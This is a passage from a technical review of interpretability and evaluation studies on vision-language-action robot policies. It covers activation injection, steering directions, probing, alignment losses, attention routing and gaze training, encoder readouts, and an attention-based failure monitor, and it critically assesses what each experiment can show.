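| GR00T N1.5 | 70.0% (93.0%) | 0.0% (97.0%) | not reported |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% (89.2%) | not reported | not reported |

Removing the instruction hurts most of these policies less on the Object suite, where the scene reveals the target, than on the Goal suite. The exception is SmolVLA, which failed in all 500 Object episodes with an empty prompt, although the same scenes were enough for OpenVLA-OFT. An empty prompt is also an unfamiliar input, so SmolVLA may have failed because the input disrupted it, not because it uses the instruction to choose the object. Success with an empty prompt is easier to interpret because it shows that the policy did not need the instruction for that task.

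The paper also reports that linear probes on the late layers of every policy can identify the category of prompt it received with over 99% accuracy. The detailed results give 99.3% for pi-0.5. Comparing this with OpenVLA-OFT's 96% success on an empty prompt uses results from two different models, and pi-0.5's own success on the same suite dropped by almost 60 points. The categories include normal, empty and negated prompts, which differ in wording, so a probe can tell them apart even if the policy doesn't understand them. In a small test, pi-0.5 completed the task in 96.7% of 30 episodes when the prompt began with "do not", compared with 86.7% for the normal prompt, even though a probe can easily distinguish the two.

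### Replaying one task's activations in another

To test sufficiency, Grant and colleagues used activation injection. They recorded a policy's activations during task A and used them to replace its activations at every time step of task B. In pi-0.5, they replaced the hidden states of all 50 action tokens in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, and success at task B dropped to 2.6%.

They then measured whether the robot was doing task A instead. Let $a^{\text{inj}}$ be the action after injection, and $a^A$ and $a^B$ the actions from normal runs of the two tasks. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way:

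$$\Delta = \cos(a^{\text{inj}}, a^A) - \cos(a^{\text{inj}}, a^B)$$

If $\Delta$ lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the comparison is a tie and the researchers exclude it. The override rate is the share of the remaining comparisons that favour task A:

$$\Pr\left[\Delta > 0.05 \,\middle|\, |\Delta| > 0.05\right]$$

Similarities of 0.60 to task A and 0.20 to task B count as an override, while similarities of 0.52 and 0.50 count as a tie. Pi-0.5's override rate was 99.6% with or without ties. For X-VLA, 60.0% of the steps were ties, and its override rate was 99.8% without them but 39.5% over all steps. The override rate also depends on how movement is measured. GR00T N1.5's rate was 57.0% when the researchers compared actions and 6.7%, with ties included, when they compared the gripper's velocity.

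The override rate can also be high when the arm doesn't retrace the recorded path exactly. In a smaller experiment with pi-0.5, all 35 episodes counted as overrides, but their average similarity to task A's actions was only 0.55. In another, playing the recorded steps in random order still produced an override rate of 87.0%. When Grant and colleagues compared the shapes of whole paths instead, 90.7% of Goal episodes were closer to task A's. The content of the activations mattered, since random vectors of the same length gave 45.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

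Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy runs motor programs tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace. The intervention itself comes close to guaranteeing this result. Overwriting the last layers replaces every change that pi-0.5 predicts while refining its starting noise $\epsilon$ with the ones from task A, so the final action is

$$a^{\text{inj}} = a^A + (\epsilon^B - \epsilon^A)$$

The paper derives this equation in its appendix and confirms that, with the same starting noise, the output is exactly the recorded action, whatever scene B contains. The result shows that the last layers contain a nearly finished movement command, as expected just before the output. It cannot show how the policy chose that movement, or whether it recognised the object to do so.

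The same reasoning applies to their test on a real arm, where they reused the recorded noise along with the activations. The arm was a UR10e running a version of pi-0.5 fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. It followed the injected task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without injection, and did so once in 48 trials with random vectors. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper there, even if the spot was empty or held another block.

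Without injection, the same policy reached for the displaced object. This suggests that the policy can follow an object moved this far, though Grant and colleagues give no count for the comparison. The replayed command dates from before the object moved, so it cannot adjust to the new position.

SmolVLA's lower override rate, 52.1%, combines injections into its action expert (78.6%) and its vision-language backbone (25.6%). Grant and colleagues suggest that SmolVLA resists injection because of how these two parts alternate. But with SmolVLA's code, they could replace only the feed-forward network's contribution to the hidden state in each layer, so the rest of the hidden state still carried information about the current scene. This made the intervention weaker than in pi-0.5, so the two policies' overall rates do not show which one depends more on the scene.

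Injecting activations into earlier parts of a policy can reveal more, because the later layers still have to compute the action. With an empty prompt, pi-0.5 succeeded in 6% of Goal episodes. Replacing its backbone activations with those recorded under the correct prompt raised success to 80%. On the Object suite, the same change raised success from 22% to 70%. The recorded activations therefore made up for most of the missing instruction, but they also contained visual information from the recorded run, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the instruction.

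### Removing and adding directions

A more selective experiment changes a single direction in the hidden state, such as the one a linear probe uses. This can change the probe's output without changing what the robot does. Suppose the hidden state contains two features that always have the same value in the training data, and the probe uses the first while the policy uses the second. Increasing the first feature then raises the probe's output but leaves the arm's movement unchanged, and deleting it doesn't affect the robot either.

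Jeong and colleagues therefore define linear steering separately from linear probing. Let $\psi$ be a physical quantity, such as the height of an object after a lift, and let $\lambda(x)$ be the policy's representation in state $x$. A vector $v(x)$ steers the quantity if its expected later value

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\psi \mid \lambda(x)+\alpha\, v(x)\right]$$

never falls as $\alpha$ increases. The vector can depend on the state, because the same change in movement may lift an object from one position and knock it over from another. They report that linear probing and linear steering in OpenVLA-OFT were both competitive with more flexible nonlinear methods.

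Grant and colleagues trained linear probes on pi-0.5's hidden states to predict the robot's actions. The probes explained 97% to 98% of the variance in those actions. When they projected the probes' directions out of the hidden states, the robot failed. Grant and colleagues report no success rates and no comparison with removing random directions, the control that amnesic probing uses in language models. The failure could mean that the policy needs these directions, or that any disturbance of this size would make it fail.

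In another of their experiments, information about the task was decodable but did not control which task the robot performed. In layer 17 of the action expert, they found the 20 of 1,024 dimensions that best distinguished four tasks, with 71.9% accuracy. They then copied the values of these dimensions from one task into another. For three of five pairs of tasks, the robot still completed its original task every time, and for a fourth it did so in 67% of trials.

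Edits earlier in the network did change the robot's choice. In LIBERO's Goal scene, where several tasks are possible, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They calculated the average difference between pi-0.5's hidden states under the true instruction and under the filler, then added this single direction at the instruction tokens in layer 2 of the backbone.

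| Edit to pi-0.5 with a filler instruction | Completed the chosen task |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 150 |
| Direction for the chosen task | 113 of 150 |
| Direction for another task | 2 of 150 |
| Random direction of the same size | 6 of 150 |
| True instruction, no edit | 139 of 150 |

This is good evidence of sufficiency, because only the matching direction worked and the rest of the policy still had to find the object and move the arm. Its scope is limited, though, because the researchers calculated the direction from runs of the same task in the same scene and used it to supply a missing goal. They did not test whether it could override a conflicting instruction.

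The form of the edit also mattered. In SmolVLA, steering with one averaged direction failed in all 150 episodes, but adding a separate difference at each token position succeeded in 26 of 50. In pi-0.5, steering worked at layers 2 and 5 after a pilot at layers 9 and 13 had failed. A failed attempt at steering may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong layer or the wrong kind of edit.

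Grant and colleagues also describe two experiments by other groups that changed which object pi-0.5 chose. Swann and colleagues (2026) gave the model an empty prompt and adjusted features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few learned directions. Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026) used a linear controller that makes the smallest change needed. Häon and colleagues (2025) changed the speed and lift height of OpenVLA and pi-0-FAST by fixing the values of individual neurons.

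Sparse autoencoders can themselves disrupt a policy. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the hidden states at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without any deliberate edit. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, but average success on LIBERO fell from 68.0% to zero. Pi-0.5 stayed above 95% success at every layer they tested. A small reconstruction error can put a number in OpenVLA's action into the wrong bin, and these errors accumulate. In most failures, the robot stopped moving. A policy can evidently depend on a tiny part of the variation in its activations, so a drop in success after an edit may come from the reconstruction rather than the edit.

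Jin and colleagues avoid this by adding only the change that an edit makes to the reconstruction. If $z$ is the original set of feature values, $z'$ the edited set and $\mathrm{Dec}$ the autoencoder's decoder, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z)$$

With this method, editing single features linked to task events measurably lowered OpenVLA's success. Single edits barely affected Pi-0.5's backbone, but editing highly scored features made its action expert collapse under nearly every method of choosing them. Because so many different edits cause the same collapse, it is weak evidence of what any one feature represents.

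### Patching after a change of wording

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi used finer changes of wording to study where language affects the action experts of pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations in the Long suite and altered the instructions in five ways, using synonyms, more general words, opposite directions (such as "right" for "left"), names of absent objects, and an empty string.

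Activation patching measures the effect of a single layer directly. The researchers run the policy with the altered instruction, but at that layer they insert the activation $a^{\text{clean}}$ from a run with the original instruction. The effect is

$$M\left(a \leftarrow a^{\text{clean}}\right) - M\left(a^{\text{altered}}\right)$$

where $M$ is the policy's error in predicting the demonstrated movement. This requires a separate run for every layer, so they used it only to check selected layers. Their main layer-by-layer results come from attribution patching, a cheaper method that estimates the effect from the gradient of the error:

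$$\left(a^{\text{clean}}-a^{\text{altered}}\right)^{\top}\nabla_a M$$

The attribution patching estimate is reliable only if the error changes almost linearly between the two activations. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in pi-0.5, where the estimates for changes of direction often had the wrong sign. Attribution patching alone therefore cannot reliably rank pi-0.5's layers or types of wording.

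In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction in the instruction produced some of the largest estimated effects, mainly in the early layers. Naming an absent object had about as much effect as using a synonym. Reversing a direction barely changed the overall arrangement of the activations, as measured by CKA, so a small change in the representation can have a large effect on the action. The comparison between types of wording is not quite even, because only some instructions contain a direction to reverse, such as those that mention a left or right plate.

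The study shows that an instruction's wording influences the predicted movement, but not that the policies understand the instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi scored every prediction against the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right one, the error rises both for a policy that correctly turns right and for one that the new word confuses. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to score the prediction against a demonstration of the new task, or let the robot act and see which plate it reaches.

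## Whether better scores go with better robot behaviour

If probe scores and attention maps measure something a robot needs, policies with better scores should succeed more often. Researchers have looked for this link in two ways. In training experiments, they add a loss that should improve a score and check whether the robot improves too. In prediction studies, they measure many existing encoders or robot runs without changing them and check whether the score predicts which ones succeed. The two designs support different conclusions, because a loss can help the robot for reasons unrelated to the score, and a score can predict success without causing it.

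### Matching a stronger image encoder

The alignment loss of Kachaev and colleagues, which raised OpenVLA's accuracy on the ImageNet probe, compares each patch token with the features that the image encoder C-RADIOv3 computes for the same patch. Let $h_j$ be the token's hidden state at layer 16 and $z_j$ the teacher's vector of 768 numbers. A small network $P$, the projector, maps the 4,096 numbers of $h_j$ to 768. The total loss over $k$ patches is

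$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\left(P(h_j),z_j\right)$$

with $\lambda=0.2$. The teacher and the projector stay frozen, so training can reduce the added term only by changing the hidden states.

Kachaev and colleagues tested the policies on simulated pick-and-place tasks under 13 unfamiliar conditions. The table shows success rates for six of them. The paper labels the conditions without defining each one, so the descriptions are the most likely readings of the labels.

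| Condition and label | Ordinary fine-tuning | Frozen vision encoder | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen objects to pick up ("Carrot") | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Reworded instructions ("Instruct") | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Unseen receptacles ("Plate") | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Strong texture changes ("Tex05") | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| New starting positions ("Position") | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
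| Object moved during the episode ("PosChangeTo") | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Alignment raised success in 12 of the 13 conditions, and the average gain across all 13 was about six points. The exception was the condition where the robot has to react to a moved object.

This gain depended on the choice of teacher. With C-RADIOv3, average success was 0.61 on the semantic conditions and 0.72 on the visual ones. With SigLIP, it was 0.54 and 0.65, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning (0.53 and 0.66). SigLIP is already one of OpenVLA's two vision encoders, so using it as the teacher pulled the policy towards features it started with. The improvement with C-RADIOv3 may therefore come more from adding better features than from protecting the old ones.

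The researchers also compared several layers, projectors and loss functions, apparently on these same test conditions. If so, the best-scoring configuration would look somewhat better here than it would on new conditions.

### Keeping the features and losing the skill

The frozen-encoder policy succeeded in 1% to 5% of episodes in every condition. Its vision encoder kept its original weights, so a probe on the encoder's output would have scored the same as before fine-tuning. Preserving visual features is therefore not enough for good behaviour. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that the fixed features no longer fit the parts of the policy that continue to change.

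The complete failure of Kachaev and colleagues' policy with a frozen encoder is unusual. In the OpenVLA team's comparison, the policy with a frozen encoder succeeded in almost half of its real-robot trials. Kachaev and colleagues' tables cover only unfamiliar conditions, so their frozen policy may never have learned the familiar task either.

Dalal and colleagues froze the entire VLM backbone of a smaller policy and trained only the parts that read from it. They tested on two modified versions of LIBERO. LIBERO-PRO rewords instructions, swaps objects or moves them, while LIBERO-Plus changes conditions such as camera view, lighting and background. Average success on LIBERO-PRO was 43.1% with the frozen backbone and 61.0% with a trainable one. On LIBERO-Plus, the figures were 59.9% and 85.1%. The frozen features in this policy supported a fair amount of control, but adapting them worked much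 better.

Anchor-Align, which penalises drift from the original VLM and teaches the model to name the direction of movement, did better than either, raising the averages to 71.9% and 90.3%. The largest relative gain, from 2.3% to 22.6% success, came when objects changed places, where a memorised movement usually fails. Two policies trained on image-and-text tasks alongside robot data scored zero on this test. Training on question answering about other images evidently did not teach them to look for the object in its new position.

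Dalal and colleagues also describe an ordinary fine-tuned policy that learned to pick up a green mug. When asked for a pink one, it reached for the green mug 90% of the time. They conclude that fine-tuning had erased colour from the backbone, but the behaviour does not establish this, because Jiang and colleagues' policies also went for the original object even though fine-tuning had not erased the new name from their instruction tokens. A probe for colour on the patches covering each mug would directly test whether colour had been erased.

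### A larger effective rank, with or without a better robot

Lin and colleagues measured both the representation and the robot's success in six settings, so we can compare how much each changed. FiberTune filters out the parts of the visual features that predict the action, then spreads the variance of the rest over more directions. The table gives the effective rank of the remaining features after each kind of fine-tuning. "General" policies had not trained on the benchmark before, and "adapted" ones had. CALVIN results are the average number of tasks completed in a sequence of five.

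| Setting | Rank, ordinary | Rank, FiberTune | Success, ordinary | Success, FiberTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN, pi-0.5, general | 4.2 | 76.6 | 0.80 tasks | 1.01 tasks |
| CALVIN, pi-0.5, adapted | 8.4 | 58.8 | 3.84 tasks | 4.12 tasks |
| LIBERO, pi-0.5, general | 6.9 | 78.3 | 92.35% | 93.35% |
| LIBERO, pi-0.5, adapted | 6.4 | 44.9 | 95.75% | 97.10% |
| LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT, general | 39.9 | 52.3 | 42.50% | 48.95% |
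| LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT, adapted | 35.4 | 48.8 | 95.35% | 96.15% |

Effective rank and success both rose in all six settings, but not in proportion. In the third row, the rank grew elevenfold while success rose by one point. In the fifth, the rank grew by less than a third and success rose by more than six points, although that policy had far more room to improve. Among the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT policies, the one that succeeded in 95% of episodes had a slightly lower rank than the one that succeeded in 43%, so a low effective rank is a poor sign of a weak policy.

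The evidence that FiberTune helps the robot is strongest on CALVIN. Over three seeds, policies trained with FiberTune completed all five tasks in 70.9% of sequences, compared with 62.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Two of the four LIBERO gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On a real arm, success rose from 93 to 100 of 128 trials. With a green block, a colour not seen in training, it rose from 15 to 20 of 32. That is too few trials to establish whether the policy generalises better to new colours.

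Lin and colleagues then tested the parts of the method separately. Spreading the variance without a teacher raised the share of completed CALVIN sequences from 61.4% to 70.5%, close to the full method's 72.1%, but barely affected LIBERO. Aligning all the visual features with those of a teacher encoder, as Kachaev and colleagues did, lowered the CALVIN share to 58.3% but raised LIBERO success from 95.75% to 96.55%.

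### Routing attention to the object

Training can also change where a policy attends. *Anchoring Attention in Clutter* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called FOCUS for a robot hand that empties a bin one item at a time. Each bin held five to seven items of the same category. A segmentation model chose an item and marked it with a coloured overlay on the camera image. An attempt succeeded if the robot transferred exactly one item, so transferring a single unmarked item would apparently also count.

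The researchers added the components to GR00T N1.5 one at a time. They also measured attention from the action tokens in three of the five configurations. For this, they divided the geometric mean of the attention weights on the marked item by the geometric mean of the weights on the background. A ratio of 1 means that typical patches in both regions receive equal attention, whatever the item's size. "Easy" bins held items that looked different from each other, and "difficult" bins held identical items.

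| Configuration | Average success | Ratio, easy | Ratio, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.57% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Mask drawn on the image | 44.55% | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mask, with attention routed to the item | 64.30% | – | – |
| Routing used in training only | 61.77% | – | – |
| Full FOCUS, with a progress estimate | 67.48% | 2.17 | 3.22 |

Drawing the mask made little difference to success. Routing attention to the same region made a large one. To route attention, FOCUS adds a bias to the attention scores before the softmax, which multiplies each patch's weight, before the weights are rescaled, by a factor proportional to

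$$\left(g_j(1-\eta)+\eta\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $g_j$ is the fraction of patch $j$ inside the mask, $\eta=0.05$, and $\alpha$ rises to 2 during training. At that peak, a patch inside the mask gains a factor of $1/0.05^2=400$ over a patch outside it.

The routing slows the policy down, so the researchers trained the policy to produce the same final hidden states for the action tokens with and without the bias. They could then remove the bias from the deployed policy and keep most of the gain. The high ratios in the last row come from a policy running without the bias.

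Success and the ratio do not always move together. In the difficult bins, drawing the mask clearly lowered the ratio, from 0.53 to 0.41, while success rose from 32.3% to 38.1%. The rise in success could be chance, but there is no sign that the lower ratio made the robot perform worse. Part of the explanation may be that the ratio uses a geometric mean, which a few very large weights hardly affect. A policy can therefore score below 1 even when it attends strongly to the one edge where its fingers will close.

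Zhang and colleagues also inspected the failures that remained with full FOCUS. In about 97% of them, the item slipped, or the hand closed between two touching items or at the wrong height. A ratio that only records whether attention is on the right item cannot detect such errors.

### Learning from where people look

FOCUS compares attention to the marked item with no added guidance, which leaves open whether the location matters or whether any narrowing of attention would help. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, included the relevant control. They recorded the eye movements of 20 people who controlled a robot through its own cameras, and turned each gaze point into a distribution $G$ over the image patches. They then fine-tuned pi-0.5 with an extra loss,

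$$\lambda\sum_j G_j\log\frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

where $S_j$ is the instruction's attention to patch $j$. The loss is zero when attention matches gaze exactly. The trained policy needs no eye tracker.

Across 18 real tasks with 100 trials each, average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. On six of these tasks, the researchers varied the loss weight and replaced the gaze data with other targets.

| Extra loss | Average success on six tasks |
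|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Human gaze, λ = 0.001 | 73.5% |
| Human gaze, λ = 0.01 | 58.0% |
| Human gaze, λ = 10 | 38.0% |
| Regions chosen by a saliency model | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| All patches equally | 49.5% |

Training attention on targets that ignored the scene made the robot perform worse, so the benefit of gaze training does not come from adding just any attention loss. The benefit also depends on the loss weight $\lambda$. It disappeared at a weight of 0.01, and a weight of 10 did serious harm, even though a larger $\lambda$ should pull attention closer to human gaze. A policy whose attention map matches human gaze more closely is therefore not necessarily better.

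If Pani and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from these results, the six tasks overstate the gain. The other 12 tasks still improved by almost nine points on average, so the choice of $\lambda$ cannot explain the whole effect.

*Gaze Prompts* compared a gaze loss with a more direct method, drawing a crosshair on the training images where the human operator was looking. At deployment, a small network trained to predict that point determined where to draw the crosshair. On six two-handed tasks with pi-0, average success was 26.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 33.3% with the gaze loss and 56.0% with the crosshair. The gaze loss lowered success on two tasks, clearing a table and folding a towel.

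The crosshair has an advantage because it gives the policy new information at every step. In a bowl-stacking task, removing it from the trained policy's images reduced success from 72% to 58%, close to the 60% achieved with the gaze loss. The gaze loss may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers kept the weight used in earlier work. Pani and colleagues' results show how much a poorly chosen weight can hurt performance.

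A task in which the robot catches a rolling ball shows why attention to an object may be the wrong thing to score. The robot succeeded 52% of the time with crosshairs at the predicted gaze point and 38% with crosshairs at the ball's estimated future position. With crosshairs on the ball, it succeeded 12% of the time, no better than the 14% without any crosshair, although the crosshairs landed on the ball in about 95% of checked frames. An attention map that matched the ball's outline exactly would have earned the highest possible score but missed where the ball was going, which was the useful place to look.

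### What a training gain leaves open

These experiments show that some of the added losses help robots. They do not show that the associated score is a good diagnostic, because each loss also changes other things. A penalty on one layer alters weights that the whole policy shares. It can also reduce overfitting or give the policy new information from a teacher. FiberTune's variance term helped on CALVIN without any visual teacher, so we can't infer what helped from the method's name for what it preserves.

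A score also becomes less informative once training optimises it. Strong attention to the ketchup may indicate that an ordinary policy has picked out the bottle, but after training with an attention loss, it may only indicate that training reduced that loss. When Kachaev and colleagues let the projector learn, average success on the semantic conditions fell from 0.61 to 0.54. They suspect that the projector learned to produce the teacher's features by itself, leaving the hidden states uncorrected. If so, the alignment score could improve with almost no benefit to the robot.

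A score is better evidence if training did not optimise it. Kachaev and colleagues' VL-Think questions provide one such score, and the alignment loss improved the answers in only some domains. Researchers could also train many policies with different losses and strengths, score them all on something none of the losses optimised, and check whether policies with higher scores succeed more often. They could then intervene on a trained policy, for instance by blocking its attention to the target, to test whether the robot relies on what the score measures.

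### Predicting success from readouts

HIVE-Bench comes closer to an independent test, because Liang and colleagues measured existing encoders without training them to score well. They computed the rank correlation between readout error and policy success across 20 frozen encoders, with policies trained on each one. A correlation of −1 would mean that an encoder with lower error always gave a more successful policy.

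Seventeen of the encoders were vision encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, which were pretrained on images paired with text. The other three were complete VLMs from the Qwen3-VL family.

| Error in reading | RoboCasa, vision encoders | RoboCasa, with VLMs | RoboTwin, vision encoders | RoboTwin, with VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded movement | −0.47 | −0.53 | −0.75 | −0.70 |
| The robot's own state | −0.39 | −0.50 | −0.62 | −0.50 |
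| Object position | – | – | −0.54 | −0.05 |

The last row is the most relevant to VLA policies, because developers build them from VLMs. Among vision encoders, those that made objects easier to locate tended to give better policies, but adding three VLMs almost eliminated this correlation. The VLMs had the highest success rates on RoboTwin, 51% to 54%, so the correlation could have weakened this much only if they also had some of the largest object errors. One possible reason the object readout failed for them is that they supply 64 image tokens per view, which gives a coarser picture than the 196 or more that the other encoders supply.

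The movement readout was more reliable, but it doesn't measure only an understanding of motion. It predicts the difference between a future command and the robot's present state, so a clear view of the arm is enough to predict part of it. A readout given only one frame had correlations of −0.50 on RoboCasa and −0.65 on RoboTwin, not far from those of the readout given two.

ImageNet accuracy, which Kachaev and colleagues used to assess OpenVLA, was a poor predictor of robot success. Published linear-probe accuracies had a correlation of only 0.07 with success on RoboCasa and 0.38 on RoboTwin, and neither was statistically significant. These correlations compare different encoders, so a drop in accuracy within one policy could still matter, but a difference of a few points is weak evidence of how well a robot will perform.

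Pooling encoders from before and after fine-tuning can also exaggerate how closely movement error tracks success. When Liang and colleagues adapted five encoders on RoboTwin, fine-tuning lowered the movement error and raised success for all five, while the object error rose for four. The correlation between movement error and success was −0.80 across the frozen and adapted encoders together, but −0.40 among the adapted encoders alone. Most of the pooled correlation comes from the gap between the frozen encoders, which had high movement error and low success, and the adapted ones, which had lower error and higher success. The pooled correlation therefore does not help in choosing between two fine-tuned policies.

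Even the best readout is only good enough for shortlisting encoders, and only on RoboTwin. The five encoders with the lowest movement error there included one whose success rate was within half a point of the best. On RoboCasa, choosing five the same way did worse than choosing at random. Each policy in the main comparison also comes from a single training run, which adds noise to every correlation.

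### An earlier link between attention and robustness

The idea that attention maps could predict success predates most VLA policies. In *What Makes Pre-trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (2023), Burns, Witzel and colleagues compared 15 pretrained vision models on robot tasks with altered lighting and textures and added distractors. For vision transformers, they scored how well the encoder's attention separated objects from their background. Policies using encoders with better scores were more robust to these changes, and the score predicted robustness better than ImageNet accuracy did.

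HIVE-Bench did not find a similar link between segmentation and control. The encoder DINOv3 beats its predecessor DINOv2 by 1.7 to 6.4 points on a standard segmentation benchmark, but policies built on it scored 19 to 22 points lower on RoboTwin. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two studies compared different things. Burns and colleagues measured how well attention outlines objects without extra training, and related it to performance under changed conditions. HIVE-Bench compared segmentation scores from published vision benchmarks with overall success. Both studies concern vision encoders, so neither tests whether a VLA policy is more robust when its action tokens attend to the right object.

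### Attention as an alarm

Attention can also help to predict whether a particular run will fail. OGAM, the monitor that Darwish and colleagues built, records how gradient-weighted attention divides among the objects and the gripper. It compares this record with one from a successful run of a similar task. Successful runs can differ in speed, so the monitor uses dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of either record to find the cheapest match. If $D(k,j)$ is the total mismatch after matching the first $k$ samples of the current run to the first $j$ of the reference, one of its two measures is

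$$\min_j \frac{D(k,j)}{k+j}$$

which rises when attention departs from the successful sequence. A robot that freezes at the start can still match the beginning of the reference, so the other measure checks whether the whole sequence has appeared. The monitor stops the robot if either measure stays above its threshold for three seconds. Darwish and colleagues set the thresholds from successful runs only.

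The tests covered OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and pi-0.5 on reworded instructions for the ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite. The monitor stopped 87% to 100% of failed runs and 3% to 5% of successful ones, depending on the policy. The median stopping time was 5 to 12 seconds in runs of up to 20 seconds. The monitor ignores the first two seconds and then requires three seconds of deviation, so it cannot stop a run before five seconds. Each policy had 130 test runs. The most successful policy completed 92% of them, so its detection rate is estimated from only about ten failures.

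This is good evidence that attention differs between successful and failed runs. It doesn't show that attention to the wrong object causes the failures, or that more attention to the right object is better. OGAM flags any lasting departure from the reference, including unusually strong attention to the requested object. The attention record also changes as the arm moves, because the gripper and the objects near it take up different parts of the image. Comparing OGAM with a monitor that applies the same matching procedure to the gripper's position would show how much of the warning comes from attention itself.

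The error rates apply to new wordings of familiar tasks. Darwish and colleagues also generated 24 feasible instructions that combined familiar actions and objects in new ways, and none of the four policies completed any of them. In 17 of the 24 cases, OpenVLA carried out a task from its training instead. These runs had no automatic test of success, so people reviewed them, and the monitor's detection rates exclude them.
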